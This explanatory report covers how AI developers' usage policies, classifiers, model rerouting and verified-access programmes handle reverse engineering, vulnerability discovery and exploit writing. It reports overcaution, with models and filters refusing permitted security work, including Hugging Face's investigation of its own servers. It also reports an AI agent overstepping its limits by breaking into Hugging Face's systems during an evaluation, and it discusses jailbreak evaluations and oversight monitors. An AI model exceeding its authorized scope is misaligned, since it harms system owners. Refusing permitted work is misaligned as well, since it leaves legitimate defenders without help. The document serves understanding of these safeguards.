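# How AI developers' refusal policies treat reverse engineering, vulnerability discovery and exploit writing

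## The security tasks in question and how a model comes to refuse them

Companies that build large AI models restrict the help those models give with reverse engineering (working out how software behaves without its source code), vulnerability discovery (searching for flaws that an attacker could use) and exploit writing (producing the code or steps that make use of such a flaw). These security tasks are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate defensive uses and harmful ones. Security professionals do this work, and so do criminals and spies. As OpenAI put it in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the two sides "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". A developer that wants to help defenders but not intruders therefore has to decide which requests for this work its models should accept and which they should refuse.

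Developers have set different limits on which security tasks their models will perform, and they changed those limits several times during 2026 as the models improved. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability that its safety framework labels Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards released with the model, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. This ability is very useful both to people patching those systems and to people attacking them.

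### From a program to a break-in

Most commercial software is distributed in compiled form, as machine instructions that a processor can run but a person can barely read. Reverse engineers use disassemblers and debuggers to work out what those instructions do. Malware analysts rely on this because they rarely have the source code. Attackers do it to look for a way into closed-source products, or to compare a program before and after a security update and identify the flaw the update fixed. In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that a patch can be enough to build an exploit from. Current models are very good at reverse engineering. On SRE-Bench, a set of 262 compiled programs derived from 19 private ones, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

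Vulnerability discovery comes next, or first if the source code is available. The US standards agency NIST defines a vulnerability in its glossary as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, notes that such weaknesses can enter as early as design and as late as deployment. Reading the code will therefore not reveal all of them. Maintainers search the projects they look after, bug bounty hunters search other companies' products for advertised rewards, and intruders search the same products without reporting what they find.

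A suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless, so people usually check it with a proof of concept, a minimal exploit that shows the vulnerability is real, such as a malformed file that makes the program crash at the predicted spot. Maintainers with two hundred reports in the queue want a proof of concept so they can decide which report to fix first, and attackers want one for much the same reason.

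Turning a crash into a working exploit can take much more work. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 challenges that OpenAI uses, gives the model a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and awards credit only if the model runs its own code on the target. Another benchmark, ExploitBench, divides the work into sixteen separate abilities. In one OpenAI trial, Astra spent 29 hours on a web browser exploit. Experts found that it worked only against a build that lacked some of the production defences, and adapting it to the official release took another 12 hours. "Exploit" can therefore refer to any of several stages, so two developers can both forbid exploit writing but stop their models at quite different stages.

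The last step in the chain is use against a live system. Penetration testers do this professionally, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. One of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* describes testers who target an application to learn whether they can exploit its vulnerabilities to compromise it, its data or its environment. The same description fits criminal intruders, who differ only in lacking permission, and the technique doesn't show whether permission was given.

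Few people need every step. A malware analyst can often stop after reverse engineering, and a maintainer after the proof of concept, but a penetration tester may need all of them.

### One request and the places it can stop

Suppose someone uploads the source code of an image-decoding library and asks a model to find flaws in it and show that one is exploitable. The request would read the same whether the person maintains the library or copied it from a public repository because a company they want to break into uses it.

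The widest layer is the usage policy, the developer's published rules on what all customers may do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". The maintainer is well within that rule, while the intruder plans to break it. The rule takes effect through the training, filters and enforcement that the developer bases on it, since publishing a rule does not itself block a request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes this arrangement for Anthropic's own models.

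Next, the model itself may decline because its developer trained it to, which is a model refusal. The refusal can be partial. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests or respond to them safely, so the maintainer might get a list of flaws with suggested fixes but no demonstration. What the model refuses can also vary by customer. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary, which it switches on for accounts it considers higher-risk. With that boundary on, the model declines most of the dual-use work it would ordinarily do.

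Even if the model would answer, a separate automated filter may stop the response, which is called a classifier block. For Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation involves cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, trained to sort responses into a taxonomy of threats, blocks the high-risk ones. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that track the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while another check runs. For customers without special access, the filters restrict large-scale vulnerability research and the development of chained exploits in particular.

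Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, an Anthropic help page current in late 2026. Something in the uploaded library could therefore trigger a block even if the maintainer's sentence alone would not. Anthropic also sets its filters to block some probably innocent requests that it would rather allow. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

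When a request is blocked, the developer may reroute it to a weaker model instead of ending the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 can scan source code for vulnerabilities, but exploit generation, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs may fall back to the older Opus 4.8. In the invented request, Opus 5.5 can therefore look for the flaws, but the demonstration may go to Opus 4.8. If the user had uploaded the compiled library instead of its source, the search might have gone there too. The user sees a notice of the switch, and Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and can block the request again. Customers who reach the model through the programming interface have to configure the switch themselves, or the request stops. OpenAI did the same early in 2026, sending suspicious traffic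 from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety* page.

Finally, account enforcement is based on a pattern of requests rather than a single one. OpenAI lists repeated attempts at exploit chaining among the things that can draw attention to an account, and its responses range from extra monitoring to a ban. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page, if a business using the API has not attached an identifier to each of its users, the entire organization may temporarily lose access because of one user's suspicious activity.

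Astra's users can also have a task stopped in a way that only looks like a refusal. OpenAI runs a monitor for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and the monitor can pause or end even an unobjectionable task. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes halt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

### Why a refusal rate depends on the layer

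Two developers can publish the same rule and refuse at very different rates, because the rate depends on how each trained its model and how broadly its filters block requests. The rate can also change within one company. Anthropic widened the margin on its filters for Fable 5, which blocks more harmless requests without requiring a change to the usage policy.

Removing one layer also leaves the others in place. In August 2026 OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as building exploit chains and bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders that removes the system-level filters, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Removing the filters made little difference, so the model itself must decline nearly all of these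 requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

Proof-of-concept exploits showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI reports that Daybreak Blue took the same GPT-5.6 Sol from 5% to 90%. The model could already do the work and would mostly have done it, but the filters blocked it. The exact gap between the two results is weak evidence, because OpenAI chose both sets of requests and they differ in more than difficulty. Still, the results are hard to explain unless different layers cause the refusals for different tasks.

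A refusal rate means little unless the reader knows which layers were running. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one cyber evaluation and complied with the other 8.5%. The requests were jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's training, and OpenAI runs its jailbreak evaluations on the model alone, without the production filters. The 8.5% figure therefore probably overstates how often attackers get what they want from the full system. The sample included no requests from honest maintainers, so the evaluation doesn't measure how they are treated.

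Rerouting makes refusals even harder to count. If Opus 4.8 answers a question that Opus 5.5 was not allowed to answer, one tester may reasonably record a refusal and another a success.

### Authorization, and why text cannot prove it

Authorization separates the maintainer from the intruder. It is permission to do a particular thing to a system, given by someone with authority over that system. If a client permits tests on three named servers for two weeks, running one of those tests on a fourth server is a break-in. Anthropic bases its treatment of high-risk work on authorization, asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

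A model cannot tell from a conversation whether a user is authorized to test a system. Anyone can type "I own this server". The model can ask for a contract, but the user can paste in a forged one, and the model cannot call the client to check. If a developer trained its model to accept such assurances, attackers would soon learn to give them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) observes that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone preparing a patch or an attack. Anthropic lets all its users look for vulnerabilities in their "own source code", according to the October 2026 text of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, but nothing in a source file proves who owns it.

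A model working as an agent sees far more than the request itself, including file paths, the project's history and the names of the machines it connects to. This context can expose a careless attacker, and a request that names a stranger's live website should look worse than one about a local test copy. But it is much weaker evidence that a user is honest, because the user largely controls what the model sees. A patient attacker can also split the job up, and OpenAI lists among its concerns users who combine individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions or accounts, into a harmful whole.

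Developers have therefore sought evidence outside the conversation, through programmes that loosen the safeguards for customers whose identity and work they have checked. According to its current *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic asks for evidence such as professional certifications, a public credit for a reported flaw or a redacted test report, depending on the applicant, and a screenshot is usually not enough. This evidence establishes who applicants are and what work they do, but not whether they have permission for each later job. For that, Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It still relies on their word, though it can identify them and revoke their access. OpenAI likewise leaves customers who build security agents on its interface to check each proposed action against the scope they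 have agreed.

Refusals can also hinder legitimate defensive work. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, they refused, Fortune reported, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Hugging Face had every right to investigate its own servers, but Anthropic's models had no way to confirm that.

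### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence on how developers handle these tasks has a gap. Usage policies and help pages set out what a developer means to forbid, but not how often its models refuse. The entry rules of verification programmes show who may apply. They don't show how much work is still blocked for approved users, and Anthropic concedes that some allowed work is blocked. Developers can test their own systems with layers switched on and off, which outsiders generally cannot do, but they also choose the prompts, the grading and what to publish. Independent experimenters pick their own prompts but often cannot tell which layer stopped them, and their results go out of date quickly because a developer can retune a filter overnight. Working researchers describe jobs they had permission to do, but people whose requests went through have little reason to write about it, so these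 complaints can't be used to estimate how often models refuse. The reasons developers give for where they draw their lines are arguments by interested parties and need checking against the other evidence.

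## What the published usage policies prohibit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers from breaking into other people's systems, but they define the offence differently. Anthropic mostly goes by whether the system's owner gave permission. OpenAI's general policy prohibits harming someone else's system and "malicious or abusive cyber activity", and doesn't mention permission. Google goes by what the model's output would help someone do. The difference matters most to penetration testers, because their job is to compromise other people's systems.

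Five texts contain these rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's usage policies on 20 November. Google last modified its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on 17 December 2024, which makes it older than every model discussed so far, and that version was still online in August 2026. Customers must accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy to join Daybreak, its programme of verified access for security work. OpenAI defines cyber abuse differently on the programme's help page, as it stood in November 2026, and in the application form. A Malay-language copy of the form, OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, was online in August 2026, with its legal terms in English.

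| Text | What makes a use forbidden | Exploits, malware and vulnerability research | Exemption for authorized security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy (November 2026) | Mostly the lack of the owner's authorization; malware and denial of service by type of activity | Names all three | Yes, for one's own systems, work the owner has authorized, bug bounties and disclosure policies |
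| OpenAI, usage policies (November 2026) | Harm to another's system; malice or abuse | Names none | None stated; case-by-case exceptions for specific partners |
| OpenAI, Cyber Abuse Policy, help page (November 2026) | Compromise of a system, including dual-use work done with malice or without authorization | Names none | Implied, since the definition covers dual-use work only if it is malicious or goes beyond what was authorized |
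| OpenAI, Cyber Abuse Policy, application form (undated, online August 2026) | A list of activities | Bans exploitation and malware; allows malware and vulnerability analysis | Yes, with conditions; also covers defence, education and research |
| Google, prohibited use policy (December 2024) | What the content facilitates | Names malware only | None specific; discretionary exceptions for education, science and public benefit |

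### Anthropic's test of permission

Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks to its policy in 2025. In its August announcement, Anthropic (2025) cited the potential for malware creation and cyberattacks as its models became better at acting on their own. Most of the changes in the November 2026 version clarify existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

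The relevant section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has eight prohibitions, six of which apply only to unauthorized activity. Without authorization, customers may not look for or exploit vulnerabilities, get into a system or raise their privileges on it, intercept communications, bypass security controls, build tools that compromise many systems at once, or develop remote-access tools that persist beneath a system's normal security. The other two prohibitions have no such condition. They cover malware and other malicious code, and denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users.

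Anthropic then exempts security research, testing and tool development from the whole section if the work is legal and meets one of three conditions: the customer owns or operates the system, the owner has authorized the work, or the work is within the scope of a bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure policy (an organization's published terms for people who report flaws to it). Someone who looks for flaws in a commercial program installed on their own laptop therefore appears to be within the rules even if the vendor never agreed, because they own the laptop. They would need the vendor's permission to probe its website.

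The exemption is harder to apply to malware and phishing. Read literally, it lets a company have Claude write test ransomware for the company's own machines. But a separate section on fraud prohibits generating content for phishing, social engineering or malware, with no exemption for security work. Penetration testers often send fake phishing emails to a client's staff with the client's consent. The network section seems to allow this, but the fraud section seems to forbid it, and Anthropic doesn't state which prevails.

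Anthropic also makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they deploy follow the policy, including when those agents act through tools and connected systems. If a tester's agent goes beyond the three servers in the contract to a fourth, the tester is responsible even if nobody instructed it to go there.

Anthropic may agree to change even these universal rules for certain government customers to suit their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate.

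### OpenAI's single clause

OpenAI's usage policies for all users cover cybersecurity in one clause, which bans destroying, compromising or breaching another's system. The clause doesn't stop a maintainer from testing her own library, but read strictly, it forbids a penetration tester to compromise a client's server, even with a signed contract. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, since the example it gives is malicious or abusive activity, and it allows approved customers to do authorized penetration testing, according to its Daybreak help page. Still, the usage policies contain no exemption for ordinary customers who do this work. The only exceptions are those OpenAI grants to specific partners case by case, such as for national security and law enforcement.

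OpenAI announced the current version in October. Its changelog for that revision covers the training of other models, protections for minors, high-stakes decisions, national security and companies that resell access, but does not mention cybersecurity.

The terms for government users of the verified programme bar offensive operations, credential theft, phishing, sabotage and several other activities. OpenAI describes these bars as consistent with its usage policies, so it evidently thinks the short clause already covers a good deal that the clause doesn't list.

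### Google's test of what the output facilitates

Google prohibits customers from generating or distributing content that facilitates spam, phishing, malware, or abuse of, harm to or disruption of anyone's infrastructure or services. The cybersecurity rules contain nothing about authorization. A penetration tester would have to argue that an authorized test doesn't harm the client, or rely on the last paragraph, where Google states that it may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. Google decides whether to make an exception, so this provision is weaker than Anthropic's exemption, which customers can apply without asking anyone.

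Google's policy is short partly by design. Google presented its rewrite of the policy as simpler language with clearer examples. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes no new rules or change in enforcement. It mentions phishing and malware among the things Google was now stating explicitly, but Google did not add exploits or vulnerability research.

### Gaps that the three policies share

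None of the three policies mentions reverse engineering other people's software. OpenAI uses the term once in its usage policies, to forbid attempts to extract the protected reasoning of its own models. A customer who takes apart a commercial product could still violate the policies, because all three companies forbid infringing intellectual property rights and software licences often prohibit decompiling. A malware analyst is less likely to face that objection, because malware developers rarely enforce their copyright.

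All three companies also prohibit getting around their safeguards. Anthropic bans intentional bypassing unless it has given prior authorization, and OpenAI bans circumvention outright, along with "unsolicited safety testing". This makes it unclear what people can do after the model refuses a legitimate request. They can presumably reword it to make it clearer but not disguise it as something else, and much of what they might try falls somewhere in between.

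### OpenAI's two definitions of cyber abuse

OpenAI's Daybreak help page defines cyber abuse as activity that compromises a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. The definition also covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Whether dual-use work counts as abuse therefore depends on the tester's intent and authorization, not on the technique.

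The application form instead starts from a list of techniques: unauthorized access, exploitation, credential theft, data exfiltration, malware, social engineering, evasion, lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to the next) and denial of service. Red teams, which imitate real attackers to test an organization's defences, routinely use many of these techniques, so OpenAI exempts defensive, educational and research uses, incident response and authorized security testing. The exempted activity must not lead to real-world harm, involve live systems without permission, or offer "actionable assistance for abuse".

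The two wordings agree on most cases but can conflict. For example, a lecturer might want a small piece of working malware for students to dissect in an isolated lab. There is little to object to under the help page's definition, because nobody compromises a system without permission. The form's definition lists malware, so the lecturer has to rely on the exemption for education. Whether it applies depends on what OpenAI means by actionable assistance, since anyone who gets hold of working malware can use it. A proof of concept raises the same difficulty, because it has to work to be useful to a maintainer.

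The form also bars assistance to sanctioned entities and identified malicious actors. This rule depends on who receives the help, so even purely defensive work for a sanctioned company would break it. The help page has no such rule.

OpenAI may have written the two definitions at different times and since moved to the shorter one. Applicants still have good reason to read the form closely, because its terms become part of their contract. If someone misuses the approved access, the customer must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties, unless the customer is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

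Customers who never apply to Daybreak may not see either definition, because both are in documents for people who want or already have verified access. Anthropic puts its longer list and its exemption in the policy that every customer accepts.

### Work that Anthropic allows and still blocks

Anthropic's filters block some work that its usage policy permits, and Anthropic notes in the policy that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation. For example, Claude may refuse to write an exploit for a penetration tester who has a client's written permission, even though the policy allows it.

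Anthropic's July 2026 help article *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described two categories of activity that the company blocks by default. Prohibited use covered activities that are almost always malicious and have little or no defensive value, such as mass data exfiltration and ransomware development. High-risk dual use covered activities with real defensive applications, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools. Verified professionals could apply to have the block on high-risk dual use lifted, but the ordinary application did not lift the block on prohibited use.

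The usage policy distinguishes people by whether they have permission. A filter can't check a contract, so it has to sort requests by activity, based on how often and how badly people misuse each kind. Because it relies on these overall patterns, it will be wrong about some individuals in both categories. Companies sometimes run imitation ransomware on their own networks to find out whether their backups survive, and the filters would have put them in the same category as ransomware gangs.

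For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four groups and responds to each differently, according to the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand. The groups are the two above, plus low-risk dual use and benign use. Anthropic says the safety margin around Fable 5's filters covers some low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones.

Anthropic has since rewritten the July article, and the October 2026 version no longer sets out the two categories. It lists what remains forbidden at every level of verified access, including the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Most of these are outcomes or aims, whereas the July examples were closer to techniques. For instance, the new list includes extortion but does not mention ransomware development. Because the list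 is not exhaustive, this omission does not show that Anthropic now lets verified customers write ransomware.

One recent rule applies regardless of authorization. On 8 December 2026 Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude to develop new or improved methods of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which its security depends. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the corresponding filters apply to all customers of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including verified security professionals. An exception for authorized work would make little sense here, because a new attack on a standard algorithm would affect everyone who relies on it, and no single owner could consent on their behalf.

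Anthropic does not intend the rule to stop people from finding bugs in cryptographic code, so ordinary vulnerability discovery remains permitted. It expects the new filters to affect fewer than 0.006% of Opus sessions, but acknowledges that they may block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and some number theory.

### Safety frameworks at xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have customer terms of their own. The first four also publish safety frameworks, which people sometimes treat as if they were rules for users. A framework sets out what the developer will do when a model becomes dangerous enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent evaluator of AI models, covers twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Mistral was not among them, which is no evidence either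 way about its customer terms.

The frameworks from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI all treat cyberattacks as a risk to track. Amazon commits to applying safeguards once a model crosses a critical capability threshold. Microsoft rates capabilities as low, medium, high or critical and uses the rating to help choose safeguards. Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, and xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmark scores, as METR notes.

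These commitments may well lead to refusals later, but they don't define what a customer is allowed to do. Someone who wants a proof of concept for a flaw in their own product can't tell from Microsoft's rating scale whether they may ask for one. A framework describes what the model can do, so it doesn't distinguish between customers with permission and those without. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds of this kind, so customers there can expect to learn more about how a company measures danger than about how it will treat a particular request.

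### Open-weight licences

Developers of open-weight models attach a licence to the download. The licences for several of the best-known models contain no rule against hacking and no mention of exploits, malware or vulnerability research. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-4.5 that July. This short, common open-source licence permits any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which adds terms on patents and on marking changes but also allows use for any purpose. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence with one extra condition, that very large commercial products display the model's name. Each licence applies to a particular release, so later models in the same families can have different terms.

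Meta placed more restrictions on the use of Llama 4, released in April 2025. The model's licence incorporates an acceptable use policy that prohibits creating malware and other malicious code, and doing anything that could interfere with the working of a computer system. The wording resembles Google's rule.

In practice, Meta has almost no way to enforce its usage policy against someone running a downloaded copy of its model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) gives two examples of how developers punish violations, which are limiting the number of queries a user can send and banning the account. Both depend on the developer running the model. When a user runs it on their own computer, there is no account to ban, and the developer cannot see, filter or record prompts. Google, by contrast, uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, according to its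 *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. It can do this only because requests pass through its services.

A licence is still a legal document, so Meta could sue a company that openly sold malware built with Llama, or withdraw its licence, and a business with lawyers may comply for that reason alone. An anonymous intruder has no such worry, because Meta would have to discover the misuse and identify the person before it could act.

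Training is the only safeguard included in a downloaded model. The developer can filter the training data or train the model to decline certain requests. But anyone who has the file can retrain the model, which is one reason critics argue that refusals by closed models achieve little. A developer or other company that hosts the model can add its own terms and filters for customers who use the hosted version.

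### From the text to the model

Developers may train a model to refuse requests that its licence permits, and a model may comply with requests that its usage policy prohibits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed far more proof-of-concept requests once OpenAI removed the filters for approved defenders, although the same usage policies still applied. Of the three companies compared here, Anthropic most explicitly permits authorized exploit work, but it blocks that work by default. Google's policy has no rule on exploits, so researchers have to test Gemini to find out whether it will write one.

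## Who can get looser safeguards, and on what conditions

People can apply for looser safeguards when Anthropic's or OpenAI's block their legitimate security work. Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since 6 October 2026: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. OpenAI runs Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue and Red. Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest security model.

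Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are for everyday defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red Team Access and Daybreak Red add penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access also covers authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that banks use to transfer money. The table gives Anthropic's terms as of 2 December 2026 and OpenAI's as of 30 November.

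| Tier | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on any paid plan | None by default; an individual's access covers one person | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations on Enterprise or API plans | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations on Enterprise or API plans | 25 | None set |
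| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations, and adults on an eligible paid plan | No figure given | No figure given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organizations | No figure given | No figure given |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations that OpenAI approves for this model | No figure given | No figure given |

### How the tiers developed

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse legitimate security work. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI offered the model to vetted defenders, security teams and selected organizations. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. In a 30 April post reproduced by the technology site Neowin, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,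 had said that the model would go to "critical cyber defenders" and that OpenAI would work with the government on trusted access. In June, an improved version went to only about 30 partner companies, according to the security news site CyberMaterial.

On 10 August, OpenAI introduced Blue and Red, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Days earlier, OpenAI had also delayed Astra because of the model's hacking ability. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of Daybreak organizations and promised it to other paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

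OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first to a limited number of Red customers (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). OpenAI tends to offer a new security model to a small group first and widen access later. For example, every Red organization can now use GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI will remove the older GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027.

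In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not release to the public, to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. The same month it released Claude Opus 4.7 with filters that blocked high-risk cyber requests. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model in the same class as Mythos. Until October, the Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

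In October, Anthropic split that single level into three and added Mythos models to all of them. A bug bounty hunter verified by Anthropic can therefore use Mythos 5.2 on a Pro subscription, but must buy usage credits for it. Six months earlier, only organizations that Anthropic picked could use Mythos. Anthropic is moving Project Glasswing members into Specialized Access, and they do not have to reapply for its current models.

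The two companies also loosen safeguards differently. Anthropic offers the same models in all three tiers but varies how much its safeguards block, so a Defense user and a Specialized user can both use Mythos 5.2, but the safeguards block them at different points. OpenAI loosens some of its general models for Blue users and gives Red users separate security models as well.

### What individuals can get

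Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but not for the tiers that cover offensive work. In August, OpenAI said that approved individuals and organizations could get either of its tiers, Blue or Red, but by November it accepted only organizations for Red. Some individuals may have Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception.

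Freelance penetration testers therefore can't get either company's penetration testing tier as individuals. With Anthropic, a freelancer might apply as a company instead. A testing firm needs only one credential from a list, in its own name, and the list includes a recent public credit for reporting a flaw, so a one-person company could qualify on paper. It would still need an Enterprise or API account, background checks, and controls on what its machines can connect to, which is a lot for one person to set up.

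Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Applicants must describe their security work and accept the terms, but they don't have to hold a certificate or show past findings. OpenAI's process includes a government ID check, an identity check like those banks run on new customers, and a review of signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. The identity company Persona runs the process. OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which leaves it plenty of discretion.

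OpenAI is stricter about how individuals sign in. They need at least two secure sign-in methods, and one must be a physical security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps. A passkey stored in software can't replace it. The rule took effect on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to comply. Those who missed the deadline would keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of access.

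Enrolling also disables passwords, sign-in codes sent by text or email, and the usual ways of recovering an account. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good. These restrictions are a reasonable precaution for an account with fewer safeguards, but a maintainer who only wants help checking a few bug reports may decide enrolling isn't worth the trouble.

### What organizations have to prove

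To get Defense Access, an organization must verify its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work and attest to basic account security. Red Team Access requires much more evidence, which depends on the type of applicant.

An in-house testing team has to meet the most requirements. The company must show that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. It must also name the team and its leader, give a rough headcount, confirm that its tests have advance approval and supply some evidence of the testers' skill. A government team goes through much the same process but doesn't have to prove that it has a security programme.

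A testing firm can apply with a single document showing either full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, or a recognized testing accreditation. Smaller firms without any of the listed credentials can still apply if they have been registered businesses for at least a year, publish information about their testing services, employ at least two certified testers and can show recent client work. Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

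These lists favour organizations that already have paperwork. A young software company with two excellent testers but no certificate or bug bounty would struggle to qualify as an in-house team, although it needs to test its product as much as a bank does. Such a company would probably end up with Defense Access, because Anthropic grants the highest tier an applicant qualifies for while it reviews the rest of the application.

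OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about what it looks for, so an applicant can estimate its chances much better with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in an intake form and proves through Persona that it is a real business, and OpenAI then checks its eligibility and suitability. Approval for Blue does not imply eligibility for Red, and buying a contract does not guarantee either.

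Anthropic also publishes reasons for turning organizations down. It may refuse those whose main business is not defensive security, or whose identity it can't confirm. It considers the legal environment an organization works in, including the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A government team testing its own network can qualify for Red Team Access, but a contractor working mostly for the same country's army may have a harder time getting it.

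### Account security

A thief who takes over a verified account gets its looser safeguards too, so both companies require more protection as access widens.

Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access requires users to log in with a second proof of identity besides their password (multi-factor authentication) and to replace their API keys, the long passwords that software uses to connect to a model, at least every seven days. From that date, the second proof must be one that a fake login page can't capture, and Anthropic no longer allows long-lived API keys.

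Red Team Access already requires the stronger sign-in, along with company email accounts, organization-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login and managed devices with malware protection. Applicants for these two tiers attest that they replace their API keys every week, but the set-up guide for Claude Console, Anthropic's developer platform, has them turn keys off altogether.

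OpenAI requires organizations to use a single company-wide login for Daybreak Red. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has listed in advance. Johnson reports that OpenAI added further identity checks for this model, more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when someone requests high-risk actions, and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself. Part of the model's training simulated the Hugging Face break-in to teach it which systems it may touch. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, also describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

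### What happens to the data

Security researchers often work with material they don't want anyone else to hold, such as a client's source code or details of an unpatched flaw. Anthropic nevertheless generally requires participants in its programme to accept data retention, because it uses the data to monitor for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which eligible organizations would store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

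Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not include zero data retention, under which the company keeps none of a customer's prompts or outputs. An organization that needs it must request it separately for the specific account and type of use. To use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention, the organization generally also has to set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

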